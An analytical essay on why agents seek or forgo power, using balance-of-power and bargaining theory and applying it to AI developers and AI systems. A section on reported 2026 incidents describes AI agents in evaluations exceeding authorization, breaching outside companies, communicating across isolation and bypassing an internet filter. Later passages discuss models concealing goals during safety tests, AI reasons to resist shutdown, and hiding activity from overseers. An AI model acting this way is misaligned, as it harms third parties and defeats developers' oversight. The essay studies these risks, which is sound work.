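Most research on this subject concerns states, which have no government above them to protect them from one another. According to *balance-of-power theory*, states resist any state that is becoming dominant by building up their own forces or forming alliances. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz summarized the idea as "success leads to failure". Randall Schweller quotes him in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, an article about the opposite behaviour, where states join the stronger side (*bandwagoning*).

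Walt (1988) argues in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that states oppose the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful. In this *balance-of-threat theory*, the threat a state poses depends on how powerful it is, how close it is, how well it can attack, and what others think it intends. The landowner's neighbours similarly consider both how much harm he could do and how likely he is to do it.

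The alliances of the twentieth century fit Walt's theory that states oppose whichever state seems most threatening better than a rule that they oppose the strongest. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet most of Western Europe allied with the United States. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria. However, it is easy to decide afterwards that whichever state others opposed must have seemed the most threatening. Walt concedes that threats would be difficult to measure, though he thinks power would be too.

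Opposition can also arise when no state wants to dominate. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how a state that tries to make itself safer often makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as aimed at them. A state in this *security dilemma* stays vulnerable if it does nothing, but if it arms itself, it may alarm its neighbours into arming too.

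### Why a rising state may be unable to promise restraint

A rising state could try to prevent opposition by promising not to abuse its new strength. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) explains why the promise may be worthless even when everyone would benefit from it.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 each year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Both use a discount factor of 0.9, so having all of it forever is worth 10. A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance in any later year. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1.

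If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to it, so A will be able to demand 80 per cent of everything from then on. Even if A lets B have the whole amount this year, B can expect only

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

B therefore attacks, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave A 30 per cent, worth 3 to A and 7 to B. But A would gain by demanding more once it was stronger, and nobody could make it keep the agreement.

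In general, Fearon shows that B will attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor, and c is what war costs B. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

B attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects A to invade. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. B has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a larger demand, A would gain nothing from its growth and B would have no reason to attack now.

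A can gain by limiting its own growth. If A's later chance of winning were no higher than about 34 per cent, B would accept any settlement that gave it at least 6, so A could keep 4, twice what it expects from the war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to others, and that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Limiting its growth helps A only if B can be sure that A will stay within the limit.

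The advantage of striking first can also make peace impossible to maintain. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1. Each has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if it defends, and each loses 0.05 by fighting. Each then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. Powell (2006) argues that preemptive attacks like this and preventive wars share the same basic mechanism. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often rule out every peaceful settlement, but he thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

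German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon argues that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war. He doesn't think it caused the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

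### How often balancing has worked

Modern European history seems to support balance-of-power theory, since Napoleon and Hitler each conquered much of the continent and then lost to a large coalition. But scholars developed the theory to explain that history, so it can't show that the theory applies elsewhere.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases outside modern Europe and finds that balancing often failed to prevent one state from becoming dominant. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers cases including the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Americas before and after European conquest. In China, several large states competed for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

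Even in the modern period, opposition has depended on the kind of power a state holds. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied alliances over the last five centuries and found that European states often combined against a dominant land power but were much less likely to combine against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, alliances against the leading state became smaller and less frequent, while alliances with it became larger and more frequent. Levy and Thompson suggest this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

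In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, Daniel Nexon reviews four books and concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though he sees a case for keeping a weak one. Other states can't be counted on to stop a rising state, or to help one another try. But even failed opposition may do the rising state great harm, so a record of which states became dominant doesn't show how often seeking power was worthwhile. It also leaves out rulers who never tried because they expected too much resistance.

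### Why opposition fails

The landowner's neighbours were easy to analyse because they acted as one. Suppose instead that there are ten of them, each of whom would lose 10 if he were hostile, and that they think there is a 30 per cent chance he is. Together they expect to lose 30, so it is worth spending 10 to stop him. But each neighbour alone expects to lose only 3, and so would not pay 10 to stop him. They could pay 1 each, but each would rather let the other nine pay. This *free-riding* can leave the landowner unopposed even when everyone sees the danger.

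People may also be slow to recognize a threat. A series of small purchases may never look alarming enough to provoke opposition, and a hostile landowner has good reason to give innocent explanations for them. Walt attributes the slow response to Nazi Germany to confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims. Later events cleared up that confusion, but by then Germany was much harder to stop.

A rising power can also divide its opponents. If stopping the landowner takes eight contributions, he can protect himself by promising cheap water to three neighbours. Qin made separate deals with members of the alliances against it, then conquered those states too. The three neighbours should therefore ask whether the landowner will still need their support once the others have lost. But each may accept his offer anyway for fear that the rest will accept it.

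### When fear makes power more attractive

The prospect of opposition can discourage an agent from seeking power, but fear of other agents can have the reverse effect. Jervis illustrates this with a game called the stag hunt, in which everyone's favourite outcome requires everyone to cooperate. The table gives one state's payoffs, using numbers that fit his description:

| | The other stays disarmed | The other arms |
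|---|---|---|
| It stays disarmed | 4 | 0 |
| It arms | 3 | 2 |

This state prefers mutual disarmament to being the only one armed, so it has no wish to exploit its neighbour. But it should arm if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to arm. If two such states each put the chance at 30 per cent, both stay disarmed and get a payoff of 4. If a rumour raises one state's estimate to 40 per cent, it arms, the other sees this and arms too, and both get 2.

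The result depends heavily on how vulnerable a disarmed state is. If being disarmed beside an armed neighbour were worth 1.5 instead of 0, the state should stay disarmed unless it put the chance of its neighbour arming above two in three. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which could take a relaxed view of continental events after the Napoleonic Wars because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal itself.

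Officials may also overlook the possibility that both sides hold back. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared three cases: Britain alone building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, Russia alone building one, and both building one. It recommended that Britain build, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the case in which neither did.

Power can create a need for more power, because an agent that acquires something may then have to protect it. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the "gateways of India", and that these gateways kept getting further from India. A powerful state may also find it harder to retreat because, as Jervis observes, others may treat a small state's retreat as normal but a large state's as an invitation to attack. An agent that would have been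 safe with little power may therefore be unable to return to that position after gaining a lot.

### When opposition rewards concealment

An agent that expects opposition can hide its gains instead of forgoing them. Suppose restraint is worth 5 to an agent, growth that nobody notices is worth 9, and growth that others notice is worth 0 because they will stop it. Restraint is then better than growing openly, but hiding its growth is better than restraint if the chance of discovery is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If others punished growth more severely, so that discovery was worth −5, the agent should hide only if that chance was below about 29 per cent. Harsher opposition therefore discourages some concealment, but it doesn't deter an agent that is very unlikely to be caught.

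Concealment can also start conflicts. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did. Fearon argues that the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had, but Russia saw no need to make concessions to a country it thought was weak. Japan couldn't just announce how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

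If agents can easily hide their strength, even one that holds back may provoke opposition, because others can't tell whether it is weak or only looks weak. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies this to states that are racing to build superintelligent AI. Satellites can help estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but they can't show what programs run inside or how capable they are. The essay also argues that a state with such a system might become too strong for anyone to enforce its earlier promises, which would give its rivals a reason to attack before it finished building the system. More openness might reduce this risk, though the author admits it could also alarm a rival that learned how far behind it was.

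### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

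To METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They went far beyond what OpenAI had authorized and gained access to another company's systems, though apparently for a narrow purpose. The incident doesn't establish that they wanted lasting power or would have sought it in other situations, but people responded to the overreach regardless of the agents' goals.

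OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

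On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

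OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By exceeding its authority, the model lost the wider use that a public release would have brought.

Governments reacted less decisively. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, but Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (September 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls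 and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as relying on the companies to police themselves (September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

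Developers could respond faster than states usually do because they were restricting systems they controlled and didn't need to form an alliance or win a war. But a company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors that don't, so free-riding could still weaken the response. Anthropic was slow to recognize the earliest breaches, which happened about three months before it disclosed them. Each of these pauses also depended on somebody noticing what the agents had done. An AI system that did want power, and expected people to respond this way, would have a reason to stay within its limits where they could check and to hide its activity where they couldn't.

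## Giving up capabilities to earn trust

An agent whose power alarms others can try to show that it means no harm. The landowner in the dry valley could tell his neighbours so, but a hostile landowner would say the same. He might do better to give up something that a hostile landowner would want to keep. This is called *costly reassurance*, a sacrifice that shows peaceful intentions because a hostile agent would not make it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model of it in 2000 to explain how states that mistrust each other can still avoid conflict.

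### What makes a sacrifice convincing

Suppose one of the landowner's wells is deep enough to drain all the others, and he is thinking of filling it in. If his neighbours trust him, they will leave him alone, which is worth 10 to him whether he is harmless or hostile. If he fills in the well, a harmless landowner loses 4 because he has less water for his crops, while a hostile one loses 15 because he also gives up his best means of controlling the valley.

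A harmless landowner gains 10 − 4 = 6 by filling in the well, and a hostile one would lose 5. Only a harmless landowner will do it, so the neighbours can trust anyone who does. In general, a sacrifice distinguishes the two when

c_T < b < c_U,

where b is the value of being trusted, c_T is what the sacrifice costs a trustworthy agent, and c_U is what it costs an untrustworthy one.

Now suppose a hostile landowner could reopen the well later, so that he loses only 6 by filling it in. He would then gain 4 by imitating a harmless landowner. The neighbours would learn nothing from seeing a well filled in, and would still put the chance that its owner is hostile at 14 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent at which they should stop him, so a harmless landowner would give up his well without earning their trust.

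The neighbours don't have to be certain that the sacrifice is permanent. If only one hostile landowner in five could reopen the well, the other four would not fill it in, so seeing the landowner fill it in would lower the probability that he is hostile from 14 to about 3 per cent.

A hostile agent may also value trust more, because it can exploit being trusted. If trust were worth 20 to a hostile landowner, he would accept even the permanent loss of 15. The condition therefore has to compare each agent's loss with that agent's gain from being trusted.

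In Kydd's model, making a gesture is risky because the other side may take advantage of it. Reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about how often reassurance works. Some theorists think states must always assume the worst about one another, while others think a peaceful state can find a gesture that is risky enough to be believed but not too risky to make.

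### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Kydd applied his model to the end of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He did not require anything from the West in return.

He promised to withdraw 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks and six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A Los Angeles Times article, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, put this at about 10 per cent of the troops in the region but more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions. He also promised larger cuts in equipment across the whole area from the Atlantic to the Urals. The table gives estimates from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a US intelligence memorandum:

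| | Held before the cuts | Promised cut by 1991 | Cut by September 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 44,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Artillery pieces | 52,500 | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft | 11,500 | 800 | 530 |

Withdrawals from Eastern Europe went faster. By September 1989, up to 2,800 tanks and three of the six divisions had gone.

The choice of forces mattered as much as the numbers. Gorbachev's cuts included tank divisions, assault troops and river-crossing units, which are especially useful for an invasion. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed them more than one who only wanted to defend his own side.

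Observers still had reasons for doubt. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits, and asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. Military spending was also straining the Soviet economy. A hostile leader might have made some of the same cuts to save money, so they were weaker evidence of peaceful intentions.

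The sacrifice was also partly reversible. Marshal Akhromeyev had said that the Soviet Union would destroy all 5,000 tanks it withdrew from Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council found that the Soviets were instead using them to replace older tanks at home and apparently planned to store many others east of the Urals. Most of the artillery from the withdrawn divisions had stayed in Eastern Europe.

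The memorandum nevertheless concluded that the withdrawal was real and would significantly reduce the Soviet army's ability to attack. A deep offensive would now require a "massive and lengthy mobilization", and the analysts thought the West would almost certainly notice any attempt to gain a short-term advantage. The stored tanks were therefore less of a problem than they would have been if the Soviet Union could have returned them to service in secret.

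Analysts had not expected cuts on this scale. Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, quote a CIA official who told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted them a week earlier. Analysts still disagreed about Gorbachev in April 1989, when a US intelligence estimate recorded that some saw his policies as largely tactical, a way to gain "breathing space", while others saw a lasting change in Soviet aims. President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, worried that goodwill towards Gorbachev would weaken Western resolve. Bush did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

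Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Soviet records prove the more hopeful analysts right. The same records show that secrecy is not proof of hostile intentions, because Gorbachev was hiding how much the Soviet Union spent on its military. He told colleagues in November 1988 that his new foreign policy would collapse if the world found out.

Kydd argues that gestures that required sacrifice, including the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, eventually persuaded American leaders to trust the Soviet Union. This is plausible, but so much else changed in 1989 that it is hard to tell how much of their trust came from Soviet troop cuts.

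### Rulers who gain by being removable

A sacrifice may show what a leader wants today, but he could change his mind, or a successor could want something else. Lasting limits on his power can reassure people even if they doubt his motives.

Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a project that will bring him 150, and lenders want 110 back. If he can refuse to repay without penalty, he will, so nobody lends and he misses out on a profit of 40. But if his subjects could and would remove him for refusing, and he values the throne at more than 110, he will repay. Lenders can then trust him with the money, and he makes the profit of 40.

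The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast used this reasoning in 1989 to explain why the English government could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and had often failed to repay on time. After James II was replaced by William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer suspend laws. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. In 1701, Parliament also stopped monarchs from dismissing judges at will.

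War with France also gave the government a strong reason to borrow, so the limits on the Crown were not the only cause of the borrowing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution. Lenders may have needed a long time to believe that the new limits would last.

A written limit doesn't constrain a leader if nobody will act when he breaks it. Myerson observes that constitutional rules can constrain a leader when people generally agree that breaking them disqualifies him from leading. If he breaks them, each person abandons him because they expect the others to do so.

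In a 2008 article, Myerson applied this idea to a leader's own supporters. A leader might need ten captains to win a throne worth 100, each of whom will fight only for a reward of 5. Once he has won, he could keep the whole 100, so the captains have no reason to believe his promises. But if they would all turn against a leader who cheated any one of them, he would pay them and keep 50. He therefore benefits from a council where they can meet and compare complaints. Without one, he could cheat them one at a time, so they might refuse to fight for him.

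### When one concession leads to another

A king who gives up the ability to default still has his army, but an agent that gives up a source of strength may be less able to refuse the next demand. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem. States bargain every year, as in Fearon's model of a rising state, but here they bargain over territory. The more land a state held the year before, the better its chance of winning a war.

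Suppose each state has half the land, and its chance of winning equals its share. As in the earlier example, winning a war is worth 10, fighting costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the state facing the demand fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it gives up one percentage point of the land and fights next year instead, it can expect

0.49 + 0.9 × (0.49 × 10 − 1) = 4.

It is therefore only just willing to give up one point. Next year it faces the same choice with slightly less land, and gives up another. In general, each concession is c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war to the state making the concession and δ is the discount factor. A more patient state concedes less each time, but it still eventually loses all its land.

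The concessions can stop if losing land has a smaller effect on a state's strength. The table assumes that the states begin with equal shares and equal chances of winning:

| How much ten points of land change the chance of winning | Where the concessions lead |
|---|---|
| 5 points | The demanding state's share settles at 70 per cent |
| 10 points | They continue until the other state has nothing |
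| 20 points | They start smaller but grow, and continue until the other state has nothing |

In the first row, the weaker state ends up with 30 per cent of the land but a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it, the same as keeping 30 per cent of the land forever, so it refuses to give up more. In the last row, land matters so much that the initial division decides the result. If the demanding state had begun with less than 40 per cent of the land, it would have had to make the concessions itself.

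None of these cases leads to war, because the demanding state can always ask for a small enough concession. Fearon shows that war becomes possible when even a small concession greatly weakens the state that makes it. A state might fight to keep a river crossing or a commanding height, since the other side couldn't credibly promise not to exploit the advantage of holding it.

An agent that wants to reassure others should therefore give up a capability that threatens them more than it protects the agent. Gorbachev's cuts came close to this. The National Intelligence Council judged that the remaining Soviet forces could still defend Eastern Europe until reinforcements arrived. Giving up the means of defence as well might have made him look more trustworthy, but it would have left him less able to refuse further demands.

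### Promises by AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI want governments, customers and the public to trust them. Even if a company deserves that trust, its AI systems may not, because an honest company can build a system that deceives it.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company updated the policy in February 2026. The earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (February 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

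Competition could lead even a cautious company to make this change. Suppose it values trust at 10, and loses 4 by pausing if its rivals pause too but 12 if they overtake it. It will keep an unconditional pledge only if it expects them to pause. Dropping the pledge is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had become less concerned about safety. But the change shows that the original pledge was weaker evidence of caution than it seemed. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy before pausing put it at a serious disadvantage, so a less cautious company could have made the same promise.

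In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff.

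This kind of access can satisfy the signalling condition, because a company with a serious problem to hide has more to lose from letting evaluators in. How much more depends on what they can see and publish. In October, Anthropic admitted six people from METR, the organization that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The terms appear in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with METR and three other organizations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes Apollo's terms, which are more restrictive:

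| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

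OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it was unfavourable. But *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

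Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is also paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. An AI company that can end an inconvenient evaluation has given up less than one that must let it continue.

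Outside pressure makes these arrangements harder to interpret. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the arrangements supported its commitments under the White House accord, and that California sued the company the same week it announced the arrangements. If every developer has to admit evaluators, admitting them no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. Evaluators may still find problems, though, which gives careless companies a reason to improve.

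### Cooperation with AI systems

People and AI systems might also need reasons to trust each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. A company that owns such a system has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent would be worth much more. The system can foresee being shut down or changed, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other, even though both would be better off if neither did.

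Threatening punishment would do little more to deter an AI system that already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off might not help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as systems became more capable. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A system might develop a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. No court could enforce a treaty against destroying humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, but courts could enforce many small trades, and each side would then lose future trade by destroying the other.

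For example, suppose either side could strike first for a one-off gain of 6, and peaceful trade is worth 1 a year to each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade is worth 10 in total, so each side does better by keeping the peace if the other does too. But trade doesn't guarantee peace. If a side that waits gets nothing when the other strikes, each should strike first if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that the other is about to.

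The proposal requires people to give up some of their control over AI systems, so it also raises Fearon's problem. A system could use the computing power it earns to become stronger, then demand better terms. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something valuable to trade for longer than many assume, because even a system that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to people. But trade may not keep the peace if the system could gain more by taking people's land and energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

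An AI system could also try to earn trust by behaving well. Good behavior is weak evidence of trustworthiness if the system knows people are testing it, because a hostile system loses little by behaving well during a test. Salib and Goldstein cite research in which models concealed conflicting goals during safety evaluations.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is hostile, and a harmless system passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time. If a hostile system can recognize the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of hostility only to about 19 per cent. If a hostile system can't tell the test from ordinary work and passes 30 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 7 per cent. Repeating a test that the system can recognize adds little, since a hostile system can behave well every time.

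People have faced the same problem with human rulers. Myerson quotes Herodotus's story of Deioces, a judge among the Medes who was scrupulously fair because he wanted power. The Medes made him king, and he had them build him a fortress and provide a bodyguard. Herodotus says he remained strict about justice, but the Medes could not have known from his fairness as a judge what he would do once they could not remove him.

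Asking an AI system to make a sacrifice may not help much either. Its developers usually decide which tools and permissions it has, so it has little of its own to give up. They may also have trained it to accept limits, in which case its acceptance doesn't show what it would do if the training failed. In a project at OpenAI, Apollo's researchers will look for more direct evidence. They will have access to training data and intermediate versions of models, and will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls and whether signs of this appear in the models' reasoning.

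## Is restraint only a way to get more power later?

Many sacrifices of power seem to work like a farmer's decision to save grain for seed. He eats less this winter so that he can have more later. The house buyer who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 gets the house and keeps $1,500 more than if he had split the difference. A rising state that limits its growth can avoid a war that would have left it with less. Ulysses gives up the use of his hands for an hour and stays alive, so he can still act afterward.

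These examples suggest that restraint is just power-seeking over a longer period. Anyone who burns a bridge, waits or disarms presumably hopes to achieve something, and an agent that can achieve more seems to have more power. Even the minister who resigns gains the ability to live quietly, which she lacked in office. On this view, the claim that rational agents seek power has no real exceptions, and its critics are considering too short a period.

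### When "power" covers everything

If resigning gives the minister power because she wants a quiet life, then staying would have given her power if she had wanted to govern. An observer could say that she sought power whatever she did, so this argument can't be proved false and doesn't predict anything.

This is a version of Gallow's objection to defining power as the costless pursuit of one's ends. He adds that power in this sense depends on the agent's ends, so we can't know what it would look like for an agent whose ends we don't know. Under this definition, one agent could also gain power without another losing any. If the minister wants a cottage and her rival wants her job, both gain power when she leaves.

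In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin imagines a magic button that achieves one of an agent's goals whenever the agent presses it. Every agent would have a reason to press it. If power is defined in terms of the agent's goals, it is as useful as this button, but that doesn't show that fleets, wells or money are equally useful.

For the claim that restraint is only a way to get more power later to be falsifiable, power must be measured independently of what the agent wants. Tarsney notes that the word "power" is ambiguous in ordinary use and can mean the ability to bring about what one desires. He argues that a measure for predicting the behaviour of agents with unknown goals must not depend on those goals. His inclusion measure meets this requirement because it compares only what an agent could bring about.

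This suggests a test that compares what the agent could still bring about from some later date if it holds back now with what it could bring about from then on if it doesn't. If the agent expects restraint to give it the wider range, and holds back for that reason, the exception is tactical. If restraint leaves it with a narrower range and is still rational, the exception is deep. If neither range includes the other, comparing them by inclusion can't settle which kind of exception it is.

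### Commitments

Suppose a commander can either fight, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, or sail home. Burning his ships would raise his chance of winning to 70 per cent but make it impossible to sail home, so neither set of options includes the other.

Tarsney's single-number measure, which averages the highest probability an agent can give to each set of outcomes, does rank the two positions. The commander scores 0.75 with his ships and 0.5 without them. Anyone who can bring about only one lottery scores 0.5, so he would score the same even if burning the ships made victory certain. He might welcome that position even though it left him no choices. The score measures his freedom of choice and doesn't predict what he will do.

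The comparison may give a different result at a later date. Burning the ships is tactical if victory would make the commander governor of a province, but the answer is still unclear if he plans to farm afterward.

### The other exceptions

Waiting to avoid opposition is tactical. A landowner might stop buying wells while his neighbours object, then start again as soon as they lose interest. His restraint can be tactical even if he never buys another well. If buying one more would provoke his neighbours into taking all his wells, he ends up with more by holding back.

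Deep exceptions can arise when gaining more power would mean giving up a lot. The woman in the cabin could cut five loads of firewood, but she cuts three and spends two afternoons fishing. With five loads, she could do everything in January that she can do with three, and also heat a second room. She enjoyed the afternoons, but they don't add to what she can do in January. Counting past enjoyment as power would make the claim trivial again.

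A fully satisfied goal can have the same effect. A man who wants only one book, and already has it safely on his shelf, might turn down a fortune because claiming it would take an hour of paperwork. He would be making a mistake if he needed the money to protect the book, but otherwise avoiding the paperwork is a good enough reason to refuse.

When limited attention leads an agent to give up options, the restraint is more often tactical. An agent that deletes rarely used tools so that it can choose more accurately among the rest may be able to do more jobs. An agent that keeps all its tools but doesn't examine some of them hasn't given up any power.

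Permanent reassurance can be a way to keep more power later, or it can be a lasting sacrifice of power for something else. Suppose the landowner fills in his deepest well for good. If his neighbours would otherwise have seized his other wells, he ends up with more water than he would have had. If they would only have stopped socialising with him, he has less water for the rest of his life and gives it up for their company, which makes the exception deep. Analysts disagreed about this kind of difference when they debated whether Gorbachev wanted a breathing space or a lasting change.

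Self-binding is harder to classify because it can increase one self's power and reduce another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Ulysses as making sure that his future self lacks the power to thwart his present plans. Suppose the Russian nobleman has a 40 per cent chance of losing his ideals. From the young man's point of view, what his older self will decide is like a chance event:

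| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| The young man | Can give the peasants a 60 per cent chance of getting the land | Can make it nearly certain that they get it |
| The older man | Can keep the land or give it away | Can do neither unless his wife consents |

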